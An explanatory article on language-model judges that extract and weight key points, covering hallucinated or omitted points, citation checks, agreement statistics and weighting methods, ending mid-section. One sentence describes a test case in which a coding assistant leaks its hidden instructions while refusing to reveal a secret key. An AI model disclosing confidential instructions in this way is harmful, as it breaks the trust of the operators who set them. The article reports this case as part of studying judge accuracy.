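# Language models as judges that extract and weight key points: reliability, hallucination and the use of repeated separate calls

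## What the pipeline does and how its reliability is measured

A language model acts as a judge when it receives a text and instructions for evaluating it, and returns a score, a choice or a yes/no verdict. Developers use judges to compare models, to check summaries and research reports, and to supply the reward signal for training other models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study, describes the basic forms of judging. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer. In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. For some tasks, such as mathematics problems, the judge also receives a reference solution.

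In a later form, the judge checks an answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces a move from one overall score to separate scores for each dimension of quality, and then to narrow criteria that can be answered yes or no. Evaluation by key points is an example of the last kind, since each key point works as a yes/no criterion.

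Language model judges now do work that people and simple formulas used to do. BLEU and ROUGE, two older metrics, count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text. They need very little computation, but two good answers to an open question can share very few words, and *From XAI to Stories* (2026) notes that both metrics correlate poorly with human judgment on open-ended text. Human graders can handle differences in wording, but they are slow. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) needed about 500 person-hours to collect human labels for 2,458 yes/no checks, or roughly twelve minutes per check.

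### Four stages and one score

A key-point pipeline runs as follows:

1. A model reads a source text and lists its key points, the short statements that a good answer should contain.
2. A model or a person gives each key point an importance weight.
3. The judge reads the answer under evaluation and returns a verdict on each key point.
4. A few lines of ordinary code combine the weights and verdicts into a score.

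The method comes from information retrieval, where researchers call a key point a nugget. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) describes a system, AutoNuggetizer, that hands the first three stages to a language model. The model drafts nuggets from a question and a set of documents, labels each one "vital" or "okay", and then decides whether an answer supports it fully, partly or not at all. Other pipelines keep people in the early stages. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIFESEARCH*, a benchmark for AI research agents, had experts write 4,014 criteria and set every weight, and left only the verdicts to a model. Their scoring formula for a single task is the usual one:

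score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here w is the weight of a key point and v is the verdict on it, 1 for met and 0 for unmet. Unmet points stay in the denominator, so missing them lowers the answer's score.

Suppose a report on a bridge closure has three key points: the bridge will stay closed for nine months (A, weight 3), repairs will cost 4 million (B, weight 2), and buses will take a diversion (C, weight 1). An answer covers A and C but not B. The table gives the answer's score with a correct list of key points and with three faulty lists. In one faulty list, the extractor has added a point D, a toll that is not in the report, with weight 2.

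| Key points in the list | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (correct list) | (3 + 1) / (3 + 2 + 1) | 0.67 |
| A, B, C and the invented D | (3 + 1) / (3 + 2 + 1 + 2) | 0.50 |
| A, C (B omitted) | (3 + 1) / (3 + 1) | 1.00 |
| B, C (A omitted) | 1 / (2 + 1) | 0.33 |

The answer is the same in every row. An invented point lowers the score of any honest answer that has earned some credit, because the answer will not contain that point. Omitting a real point can raise the score of an answer that missed it or lower the score of one that covered it.

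*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for rubric grading, adds negative weights for faults to the formula. If the bridge answer also gave a false reopening date, and the rubric set a penalty of 1 for that, the score would be (4 − 1) / 6 = 0.50, since only positive weights enter the denominator. The judge may also reply that it cannot assess a criterion, and the user chooses how to score that criterion. If the judge could not assess B, skipping it would give the bridge answer 1.00, and counting it as zero would give 0.67. The setting can therefore change the score by a third of the scale, and few readers of a benchmark will look it up.

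### Hallucination at each stage

A hallucination is output that the source does not support or that is false. What it looks like depends on the stage.

During extraction, a hallucination is an invented key point, such as the toll. *RubricRAG* (2026) measures this by comparing model-written criteria with a human-written reference list. The hallucination rate is the share of generated criteria that match nothing in the reference list, and the miss rate is the share of reference criteria that no generated criterion covers. Calling every unmatched criterion a hallucination is somewhat harsh, because a criterion can be true and useful but absent from the human list.

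Checks against the source text have found few invented claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses and found one that misstated its source. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) reports invented claims in 3 of 50 sets. The first rate is per claim and the second is per set, so they do not contradict each other. Both studies split an answer into all of its claims, which is probably easier than choosing the main points of a long document.

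A weight is a matter of degree, so a bad one is more a misjudgment than a hallucination, although the model's stated reason for it may well be invented.

At the judging stage, many pipelines ask the judge to back each verdict with a quotation, and the judge may produce one that the text does not contain. A simple text search can catch this. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran such a search in *Verifiable by Construction*. They had 14 models answer 222 clinical questions from four medical guidelines and support every claim with an exact quote. The pass rate for quotes was 66.2% for gpt-4.1-mini, 69.0% for claude-haiku-4.5, and 97% to 100% for most of the larger models. A quote also fails if the model has paraphrased it or cited the wrong section, so the failure rates overstate outright fabrication. The models were writing answers rather than grading them, but a judge that must quote its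 evidence faces much the same task.

A real quote may not fully support the claim it is attached to. Claude-opus-5 attached real quotes to 98.0% of its claims, but only 37.1% of the claims were fully supported by their quotes. For example, one claim recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quote gave only the dose and no starting week. When Zhang and colleagues had a model search the guideline sections for the missing support, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%, which suggests that most of the shortfall came from quoting too little of the guideline rather than from inventing claims.

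The remaining form is a verdict without evidence. In one case that Peng and colleagues describe, a coding assistant refuses to reveal a secret key but quotes its hidden instructions while refusing. The criterion is that the assistant avoids quoting those instructions, and the judge marks it met because the assistant kept the key secret. Peng and colleagues found two recurring errors in the wrong verdicts they read. Sometimes a judge treats a criterion as fully met on partial evidence, as it would if it marked B met because the bridge answer called the repairs "expensive". At other times it adds a requirement that the criterion does not contain, for instance by marking A unmet because the answer gives no closing date. Only the first error rests on absent evidence, but both produce a wrong v in the formula.

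Strong judges make these errors in a minority of cases. Peng and colleagues measure balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success rate on criteria the answer meets and its success rate on criteria the answer does not meet. Random guessing would score 50. The best of 18 models scored 94.7 on research reports and 89.4 on long records of coding work. Human annotators averaged 94.5 and 90.5 against the same final labels.

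### Splitting a task and repeating a call

Pipelines make extra calls either to split the work or to repeat it. Splitting means sending different questions as separate requests. For the bridge answer, one call would judge A, another B and another C, and no call would contain the verdict from another. Extraction and weighting can also be split into separate calls. Repeating means sending the same request several times, then comparing the outputs, taking a vote or averaging them. A combined call that covers A, B and C, sent five times, is repetition without splitting.

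With repeated separate calls, the pipeline makes a separate call for each key point and runs each call several times. Three key points with five runs each take 15 calls, whereas a single combined call would cover all three points once.

Splitting a combined call into separate ones changes what the model reads before it answers, while repeating a call keeps the input the same and draws another random sample of the model's output. If a pipeline moves from one combined call to 15 repeated separate ones and its accuracy improves, nobody can tell from that result which change was responsible. Peng and colleagues test the two changes separately, first varying the number of criteria per call and then the number of votes.

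Rao and Callison-Burch's toolkit by default makes a separate call for each judge on each criterion, so N judges and M criteria require N × M calls. Two judges grading three research systems on 931 criteria produced 5,586 verdicts. The judges were different models, however, so the second set of verdicts was not strictly a repetition, and differences between the two sets could reflect the change of model as well as random variation between calls.

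### Reliability and validity

Run-to-run reliability is how consistently a judge gives the same output for the same request. Validity is how accurate that output is. Suppose a judge marks B as met on each of ten runs, although the bridge answer never mentions repair costs. Its reliability is perfect, but its verdict on B is wrong every time, so the answer scores 6/6 = 1.00 on each run instead of 0.67.

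A judge can be more consistent than another and still be less accurate. Wang and colleagues ran several judge configurations three times each on 402 criteria that had human labels. Gemini 3.5 Flash with reasoning switched off gave identical verdicts on 99.0% of the criteria, the highest share of any configuration, but had the lowest accuracy, 75.62%. Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning effort gave identical verdicts on only 94.5% but had an accuracy of 84.00%. When the researchers set Gemini 3.1 Pro's temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero, its consistency rose to 98.0% and its accuracy fell slightly to 83.50%.

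*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found a wider gap between consistency and agreement with human graders in two small judges that scored 300 answers from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same score in all three runs for 97.3% of the answers. Its correlation with the average score of nine human graders was only 0.275, where 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no linear relation. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 92.3% and 0.340. Both judges are weak by current standards, and a very small model wrote the answers, so these correlations are weak evidence about the judges that developers use now. LLaMA-3-8B also scored answers 23 points too high on average. Correlation cannot detect a constant error of that kind, because adding 23 points to every score leaves it unchanged.

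Validity also depends on who supplies the human labels. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's ratings of 1,600 summaries with those of three experts and five crowdworkers, who had each rated every summary. The judge's average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers were not answering at random, since any one's ratings predicted the rest of the group's with a correlation of about 0.62. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the judge's did. The crowdworkers' scores varied with the source article but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, which suggests that the two groups were rating different things. The cause remains open, because this is one dataset and the experts had a second round in which they could see each other's scores. The result is still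 a good reason to distrust any agreement figure reported without a description of the graders.

### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same label. It flatters raters when one label is common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

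Suppose a judge and a human each give verdicts on 100 key points.

| | Human: met | Human: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: met | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| Judge: unmet | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The judge and the human agree on 85 of the 100 items (75 met and 10 unmet), so observed agreement is 0.85. The judge marks 85% of the items as met and the human marks 80%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would mark an item as met 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 of the time and as unmet 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 of the time, so chance agreement is 0.71. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48. A judge that marked every item as met would agree with this human 80% of the time and have a kappa of zero. If the judge and the human each used the two labels equally often, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

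*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports both percentage agreement and kappa for 21 judges. On MT-Bench, a set of pairwise comparisons with expert human choices, it equates 85% agreement with a kappa of about 0.48 and attributes the gap to chance agreement. That explanation seems incomplete, because MT-Bench has three labels (first answer, second answer, tie), and if these were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa near 0.78. Much of the difference probably arises because the percentage excludes comparisons that the human called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. The paper's broader warning that a reliable judge may not be valid still holds. Qwen 3 8B had the highest run-to-run reliability of the judges tested, 0.992, but a kappa of only 0.289 on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers.

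Two other coefficients appear often in this literature. Krippendorff's alpha is similar to kappa, works for any number of raters, and also handles ordered and numerical scales. The intraclass correlation applies to numerical scores and estimates how much of their variation comes from real differences between the items rather than between raters. It was 0.996 for the average of Tiwari's nine graders.

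Human raters seldom agree that closely on yes/no criteria. The experts who labeled Wang and colleagues' 402 criteria had an average kappa of 0.715 with one another before they discussed their differences. Peng and colleagues report 0.808 between two groups of annotators, and *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives a human average of 0.801 for grading the accuracy of answers. The tasks differ, and kappa depends on how common each label is, so these figures are only a rough guide. Even so, a judge with a kappa of 0.75 against human labels agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other.

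## Extracting key points from a text

Evaluation by key points began in 2003 at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of evaluations organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as a way of grading answers to "definition questions". A good answer to such a question combines several facts, so graders have no single correct phrase to look for. In the procedure that Ellen Voorhees described, a NIST assessor read the relevant documents and listed "nuggets", facts that the assessor could judge as either present in an answer or absent. The assessor marked as vital the nuggets that any good answer had to include, then noted which nuggets each system's answer contained, whatever the wording.

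Writing a list of key points, or nuggets, and matching texts against it by hand is slow. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2025) measured about 2.5 hours per question for writing the list alone. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes an evaluation of reports based on multilingual sources, in which assessors compared 24,399 report sentences with the nugget lists and found that 9,485 mentioned at least one nugget. For the longer reports, the organizers kept the human-written nuggets but used a model for the matching.

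### AutoNuggetizer step by step

AutoNuggetizer, which the previous section introduced, can do all of the assessor's work. Pradeep and colleagues used it in TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a document collection and writes an answer from what it finds. The model was GPT-4o, and the process ran as follows:

1. A person or a separate model grades retrieved passages for relevance to the query. The passages are typically 500 to 1,000 characters long, and every one graded at least "related" goes to the extractor.
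2. The extractor starts with an empty list and updates it as it reads more passages. Each nugget has 1 to 12 words, and the list may hold at most 30. The prompt forbids redundancy and requires decreasing order of importance.
3. The model labels each nugget "vital" or "okay", handling up to ten nuggets per call.
4. The list is cut to the 20 most important nuggets. This usually removes a few "okay" nuggets, but it also removes vital ones if there are more than 20.
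5. The model reads an answer and gives each nugget one of three labels: support, partial support or no support. Again it handles up to ten per call.
6. The main score, "vital strict", is the number of vital nuggets with full support divided by the number of vital nuggets. A second score, "all strict", does the same for the whole list.

Partial support adds nothing to either score. In the formula from the previous section, vital strict weights vital nuggets at 1 and "okay" nuggets at 0.

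One of the 2024 queries was "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade". The table lists five of the nuggets that the model extracted, in paraphrase, with the model's labels for one answer.

| Nugget | Importance | Match |
|---|---|---|
| The rulers took captives and sold them to European buyers | vital | support |
| The rulers went to war in order to take more captives | vital | no support |
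| The rulers accepted guns as payment for slaves | vital | partial support |
| The trade could not have grown so large without the rulers | vital | support |
| Slavery within Africa grew as a result of the rulers' trade | okay | partial support |

On these five nuggets alone, the vital strict score would be 2/4 = 0.50 and the all strict score 2/5 = 0.40. An earlier report on the system, *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024), prints the full answer. That answer lists guns among the goods that rulers received and describes the exchange of captives for weapons. The partial support label for the third nugget therefore looks too harsh, and full support would raise the vital strict score to 0.75.

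### The comparison with human assessors

The 2024 track had 301 queries, and research groups submitted 146 runs, where a run is one system's answers to all the queries. NIST had the resources to judge only the two highest-priority runs from each group, 45 in all, and finished judging them for 56 queries. Assessors edited a list of key points drafted by the model for 36 of these queries and wrote the list from scratch for the other 20. In both cases, the same assessor then matched the list to the answers, without seeing any model output at that stage.

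Pradeep and colleagues ranked the runs once by the human scores and once by the fully automatic scores, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. On vital strict, tau was 0.887 for the queries with edited lists and 0.727 for those with handwritten lists. Ignoring ties, the rankings agreed on about 94% and 86% of pairs, respectively. Some of the difference comes from there being fewer queries with handwritten lists, since tau for the edited lists fell to 0.826 when the researchers used only 20 of those queries.

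Agreement on single queries was much weaker. When the researchers computed tau within each query and averaged the results, they got values between 0.36 and 0.54, depending on the type of list and the score. For the vital strict score with edited lists, tau was 0.490, which means that about 75% of system pairs were in the same order in both rankings, compared with 50% by chance. Averaging over dozens of queries probably cancels many errors, but on a single query a few wrong verdicts on 14 or 18 nuggets can reorder the systems. Pradeep and colleagues themselves call the method inadequate for debugging individual answers.

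Much of the disagreement came from the lists. When the researchers kept the edited lists and automated only the matching, the average tau within queries rose from 0.490 to 0.662. A developer who can use human work at only one stage should therefore probably use it on the list, which people write once per query and can reuse for every system.

Even the high correlations between whole rankings need some caution, because weak systems are easy to tell from strong ones and a field with many weak systems will produce a high tau. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Walden and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Clarke and Dietz of another comparison between manual and automatic assessment, in which tau was 0.89 across 75 systems but only 0.51 among the top 20. The top-20 figure is the relevant one for choosing between two good systems.

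### Is the model stricter than people?

Pradeep and colleagues also report that the model matched nuggets more strictly than the assessors did. The table gives the percentage of each label when people and the model matched the same lists to the same answers.

| List | Matched by | Support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | People | 35.6 | 6.6 | 57.9 |
| Edited | Model | 27.2 | 18.7 | 54.1 |
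| Handwritten | People | 33.6 | 3.5 | 62.9 |
| Handwritten | Model | 24.6 | 17.6 | 57.8 |

The model chose "full support" and "no support" less often than people did, and "partial support" more often. The strict scores count partial support as zero. If it earned half a point, the edited lists would average 38.9% for people and 36.6% for the model, a gap of about 2 points instead of 8. Pradeep and colleagues add that another prompt or model might behave differently, and that they did not measure how much assessors differ from one another.

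Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2025), in *LongRecall*, found a similar tendency in a different setting. They and three models judged whether a statement from a generated answer matched a reference fact, using 80 pairs from each of two datasets. Agreement was high overall, but when the human majority and the model majority differed, the humans had usually accepted a match that the models rejected. For example, the humans accepted an answer that described the location of the town of Pittston correctly but left out the county given in the reference fact, while the models rejected it.

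Other results from the same study are evidence against a general rule, because one model was much too lenient and another tended to be too strict on the same task. The LongRecall pipeline splits both texts into facts, uses word overlap and then similarity of meaning to find a few candidate matches for each reference fact, and has a model check those candidates. The researchers examined 50 difficult cases from each of three datasets. With Gemini 1.5 Flash as the checker, 28% of the cases in each dataset were false matches. With Qwen-2.5-32B, 6% to 14% were, but Qwen wrongly rejected more true matches.

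The LongRecall pipeline did better than a single prompt containing every reference fact and every generated fact. On the QAMPARI dataset, 78% of the matches reported by the pipeline were correct, compared with 36% for the single prompt using the same Gemini model. With the single prompt, the model often matched a reference fact to itself instead of to a fact in the answer. LongRecall changes several things at once, including the filtering and the instructions, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from making separate calls.

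### Model-written lists against human-written lists

A later system by Li and colleagues stores each key point as a question with one or more accepted answers. It summarizes every document, writes one to six question-answer pairs from each summary, merges pairs with equivalent questions, and keeps the top 20. The resulting system rankings had a tau of 0.734 with rankings that used human-written key points, and 0.505 with rankings for which people also did the matching. The second figure is lower probably because it includes errors from both writing the key points and matching them.

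An older result on news summaries shows the same difference between ranking systems and grading single texts. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 check how many key facts each summary covered. For individual summaries, the correlation between GPT-4's completeness scores and human scores was 0.688 when people had written the key facts and 0.571 when GPT-4 had extracted them. For whole systems, it fell only from 0.949 to 0.905.

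These comparisons used models that are now much weaker than the best available, and Li and colleagues found that a strong extractor was important to their results. Newer models would probably do better, but their agreement with a human list would still be limited because two people would write different lists.

### How extraction fails

**Omission.** *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well DeepSeek V3, a low-cost model, lists the legal issues that Italian tax courts decided in their judgments. The model missed far more issues than it invented. Two tax-law experts made their own lists before seeing the model's. On the 20 judgments that both experts read, one found 47 issues, the other 37 and the model 30. Twenty-eight of the model's issues were correct, or 60% of the first expert's list and 76% of the second's. On the larger sets of 35 judgments that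 each expert read, the figures were 70% and 82%.

Two facts make these rates less concerning. The researchers prompted for the main issues, "typically one or two", and so accepted some omissions in exchange for fewer false issues. The experts also disagreed with each other, with the second missing 21% of the issues on the first expert's list.

Piccioli and colleagues found that omission was worse on long judgments with several issues, where a single prompt produced output that was too brief. They noticed that the model seemed to have a preferred output length. When the section containing the court's reasoning had at least 4,100 characters, they used one call to list the issues and then a separate call to fill in the details of each. They observed the effect of length during development and did not run a controlled test of it. They expect that a stronger model could manage with one prompt.

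AutoNuggetizer avoids one very long input by updating its list of nuggets over successive passages. However, its limit of 20 nuggets still forces omissions on any topic with more than 20 important facts. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers broke each of that year's longer queries into as many as ten subtopics and mapped the nuggets to them. A reviewer could then at least check for missing facts in any subtopic that has no nuggets.

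**Invention.** Only 4 of the 78 issues (5%) that DeepSeek V3 extracted from the full set of 50 judgments were absent from the experts' lists. This rate is higher than the one misstated claim in 410 reported in the previous section, but deciding what a court treated as a separate issue takes more interpretation than restating a sentence.

A key point can be true but too coarse to include important details. *Extract, Match, and Score* (Hu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from financial analysis in which a short version of a point about revenue is accurate but omits the figures an analyst would need. An answer with no figures could then receive full credit.

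Points that are too fine cause the opposite problem. For the query about African rulers, the edited list included three separate "okay" nuggets for the sale of war captives, criminals and debtors. The sample answer did not mention these groups, so it missed three nuggets for what is arguably one detail. Li and colleagues summarize documents before extracting points because models that work directly from a document tend to extract details specific to it instead of points relevant to the broader question.

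None of these studies reports how often a model extracts points that are too narrow or too broad. The closest measurement comes from the two tax-law experts, who gave the model's issues an average of 4.61 out of 5 for having the right level of detail. The two experts gave identical scores on only 64% of the issues, a lower rate than for any other quality they scored, which suggests that the right level of detail is partly subjective.

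**Duplicates.** A repeated point counts twice. If the list for the bridge report contained point A in two wordings, each with weight 3, an answer covering A and C would score 7/9 = 0.78 instead of 0.67, and one covering only B and C would fall from 0.50 to 0.33. Instructions alone do not prevent duplicates. AutoNuggetizer's prompt forbids redundancy, but the full list for the African rulers query has one vital nugget about waging wars to capture slaves and another about capturing slaves from raids and wars.

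Li and colleagues remove duplicates in two stages, because checking every pair among 1,000 questions would take 499,500 comparisons. A small model first finds pairs with similar meanings, and a larger one then decides whether they ask the same thing. Storing questions separately from their answers helps the method merge "What is the Statue of Liberty's height?" and "How tall is the Statue of Liberty?" into one key point that accepts either 305 feet or 93 meters. The method can also merge questions that differ, because it groups two questions if both match a third, even if they do not match each other.

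Hu and colleagues deliberately keep duplicate points. They also extract points from the answer being evaluated, where repetition is a fault that the score should reflect. This reasoning does not apply well to the reference list, where a duplicate gives a point unintended extra weight.

Many pipelines split sentences into smaller claims. FActScore, an influential early example from 2023, splits machine-written biographies into atomic facts and calculates the percentage that a source supports. A claim cut from its sentence may no longer make sense. For example, "It will stay closed for nine months" is useless as a key point unless "it" is replaced with "the bridge". LongRecall uses an additional prompt to replace pronouns and vague descriptions with names. Ardestani and colleagues reviewed a sample of the results and found no unresolved references. However, their pipeline mostly split texts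 at list items and sentences, and cutting a sentence into several claims is harder.

### Quotation and citation checks

The previous section described a text search for checking the quotations in verdicts, and the same search can check extracted key points. The program rejects any key point whose supporting quotation is not in the source. It should ignore differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation, or a stray line break could make it reject a genuine quotation.

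In the bridge example, this check would probably remove the invented toll, because the report contains no sentence about one. It would not catch a missing point B, because a point that was never extracted has no quotation to check. It would also not catch a misread quotation. Suppose the report says engineers had feared a two-year closure. The extractor could quote that sentence exactly and still list "the bridge will stay closed for two years" as a key point.

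Requiring a quotation is useful mainly because ordinary code can verify it. It does not necessarily improve the model's decisions. Song and colleagues tried it as one of several prompting techniques for checking summaries and found that combining all the techniques was not always best. For matching key facts, they recommend plain step-by-step instructions.

Piccioli and colleagues apply the same idea to legal citations. The model lists the laws and earlier cases that the court relied on for each issue, and a program looks for each citation in the judgment in three ways:

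1. It searches for the citation's text, ignoring capitals, spaces and punctuation.
2. If that fails, it converts the citations in both texts to standard legal identifiers and compares them.
3. If that fails too, it looks for the citation's number and then for its year within 100 characters of the number.

General legal principles, such as proportionality, have no number or year. The program keeps one only if its name appears both in the judgment and on a list of 182 principles that the experts approved. The table shows the results for 264 citations from 50 judgments.

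| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False citations | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Valid citations | 7 | 226 | 233 |

The check reduced the share of false citations from 11.7% to 0.9% but also removed 3% of the valid ones. The 11.7% figure overstates how often the model invented text, because 12 of the 31 false citations were phrases that appeared in the judgment but that the model had wrongly called legal principles. The other 19, or 7.2% of all 264 citations, were absent from the text.

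Both false citations that survived were made-up cases whose number and year happened to appear in the judgment, but with the wrong court. A more common problem is a real citation used badly. Of the model's citations that remained after the check, the experts considered only about 73% relevant to the issue. The model also explained why the court had cited some of the sources, and about 19% of those explanations did not match how the court used them. In Zhang and colleagues' clinical test, described in the previous section, many quotations were also real but did not fully support their claims.

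These checks can only remove material, so a pipeline that relies on them should start with a generous list. A later section covers another way to look for missing points, which is to extract several times and compare the results.

### When people edit the model's draft

Human editing can add missing points as well as remove false ones. At TREC 2024, the assessors who edited drafts received 30 nuggets per query, without importance labels, along with the relevant documents. They could add, delete or combine nuggets. The finished lists averaged 14 nuggets, about the same as the handwritten ones. Editing took about an hour per query, compared with 2.5 hours for writing a list from scratch. Pradeep and colleagues take the hour as evidence that the assessors did not simply approve the drafts.

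The time spent and the shorter lists suggest that the assessors did real work, but they do not show that the assessors would have chosen the same points without a draft. People who see a suggestion first tend to stay close to it, an effect known as anchoring. The automatic rankings agreed more closely with rankings from edited lists than with those from handwritten lists, even when the number of queries was the same (0.826 against 0.727). Pradeep and colleagues mention anchoring as a possible reason, but the edited and handwritten lists also covered different queries, so the comparison cannot show whether anchoring caused the difference.

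Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argues that reviewing nuggets drafted by a model invites "rubber-stamping", in which people under time pressure approve whatever the model proposes. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) points out that such nuggets remain traceable to the model even after people filter them, so a capable system under test could reproduce or approximate them and score well partly because it resembles the extractor.

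Dietz's alternative reverses the order, with the expert working before the model. The expert reads answers from several systems, in random order and with the systems' names hidden, highlights important passages and writes notes. The expert also decides whether an answer must have, should have or should avoid each point. The model then turns the notes into consistently worded nuggets, which the expert can edit. Before accepting a nugget, the expert can see which answers it would match and change the wording if it is too broad or too narrow.

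This should reduce anchoring on the model's choice of points, but experts who work from system answers may overlook a fact that every system missed, which is the kind of omission a good list should catch. Dietz presents a prototype without measured error rates, so its advantage over editing a draft is still untested. For now, a low-effort precaution is to have someone write a few lists without seeing any draft and count how many of their points are missing from the edited versions.

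## Assigning importance weights

After extraction, a model or a person decides how much each key point adds to the score. These weights can change which of two answers scores higher only if each answer covers a point that the other misses. An answer that covers points A, B and C from the bridge report scores higher than one that covers only A and C under any positive weights. If one answer covers only A and another covers only B and C, the second scores higher under equal weights, 0.67 to 0.33, but weights of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C give both answers 0.50.

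### Numbers, levels and averages

The simplest method is a single call in which the model reads all the criteria and returns a number for each. The model has to compare all the criteria with each other at once and express the result on a scale with no fixed meaning. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that models give inconsistent numerical ratings and show anchoring when they rate several qualities at once.

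Many pipelines ask for a level instead of a number. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which describes a way to train models on rubric scores, defines four:

- **Essential:** critical facts or safety checks, without which the response is invalid.
- **Important:** key reasoning or completeness, with a strong effect on quality.
- **Optional:** style or extra depth that would be nice to have.
- **Pitfall:** common mistakes or omissions.

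AutoNuggetizer's "vital" and "okay" labels serve the same purpose with two levels, as do the "essential" and "additional" labels in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026). Someone still has to assign a number to each level, but can do so once for all rubrics. The definition of "essential" is also stricter than the usual weighted average, which lets an answer that misses an essential criterion keep its credit for everything else.

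*Prompting a Weighting Mechanism into LLM-as-a-Judge in Two-Step* (Xie, Gwizdz and Feng, 2025) defines three levels of importance in the judge's instructions. The levels are meant to stop judges from rejecting a good answer over a small omission, such as a software release date when the user had asked about a feature. Critical facts answer the question directly, supporting facts add context, and trivial facts are optional, so omitting them carries no penalty. In a single call, the judge sorts the facts in a reference answer, looks for them in the answer under evaluation and returns a final score, with no code applying fixed weights.

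On 192 questions about software documentation, a judge without these instructions agreed with human verdicts 85.9% of the time. Five models then re-evaluated the answers with the instructions and agreed 88.5% to 95.8% of the time. Weighting may explain only part of this gain. The original judge, a customized GPT-4o, was not one of the five, so the model changed along with the prompt. The new prompt also told judges to accept relevant facts that the reference answer lacked. Running each of the five models with and without the three importance levels would have isolated the effect of weighting.

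Another option is to ask for numbers several times and average them. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, a test of AI systems that write research reports, do this in a method called RACE. The judge weights four dimensions of quality for each task: comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. It does so in T separate trials, and the final weight of a dimension is the average:

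W = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_T) / T

For each dimension, the judge then writes criteria and gives them weights that add up to 1. A criterion's share of the total score is its own weight multiplied by its dimension's weight, and only the dimension's weight is an average. The judge scores the report and a reference report on every criterion. The final score is S / (S + R), where S is the report's weighted score and R is the reference report's, so a report that scores the same as the reference gets 0.50.

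To test what the weights contributed, Du and colleagues removed them and compared the results with expert ratings of reports on 50 tasks. Their overall measure, in percent, is the average of one agreement rate and three correlations.

| Version of RACE | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Full method | 72.56 |
| No dimension weights | 71.94 |
| No criterion weights | 71.60 |
| No weights at all | 72.11 |
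| No reference report | 68.19 |

All the weights together added 0.45 points, while the reference report added more than 4. Removing one set of weights lowered the score more than removing both, which suggests that the differences between the first four rows are mostly noise. The agreement rate alone, which measures how often the judge and an expert prefer the same report, was 71.33% with weights and 71.11% without. Each task had four reports, which make six pairs, and three experts. If each expert's preference counts separately, there were 900 comparisons, and the weights produced a net gain of two agreements.

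### Comparing criteria in pairs

A model can also compare two criteria at a time. The mathematics comes from the analytic hierarchy process, a decision method that Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. In its standard form, a person rates how much more important one criterion is than another on a scale from 1 to 9. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) gives that task to a model. In Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), Yang and colleagues give the model the easier task of choosing the more important criterion, or neither.

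ICW works as follows:

1. For each pair of criteria, the model receives the user's prompt, the full rubric and the two criteria to compare. It chooses one or answers "neutral", with a reason of at most 25 words.
2. A separate call repeats the comparison with the two criteria in the opposite order. ICW counts one criterion as more important only if it wins both times.
3. A program enters the results in a matrix. The entry for a winner against a loser is a fixed ratio, such as 2, and the entry for the loser against the winner is the inverse, 1/2. If neither criterion wins in both orders, both entries are 1.
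4. The program calculates the weights from the matrix, along with a measure of how far the comparisons contradict one another.
5. If that measure is above a threshold, the model compares every pair again, and this time it sees all the earlier choices and reasons. The new matrix replaces the old one only if it is more consistent.

Suppose the model ranks A over B, A over C and B over C in the bridge example, and the ratio is 2. The matrix is:

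| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

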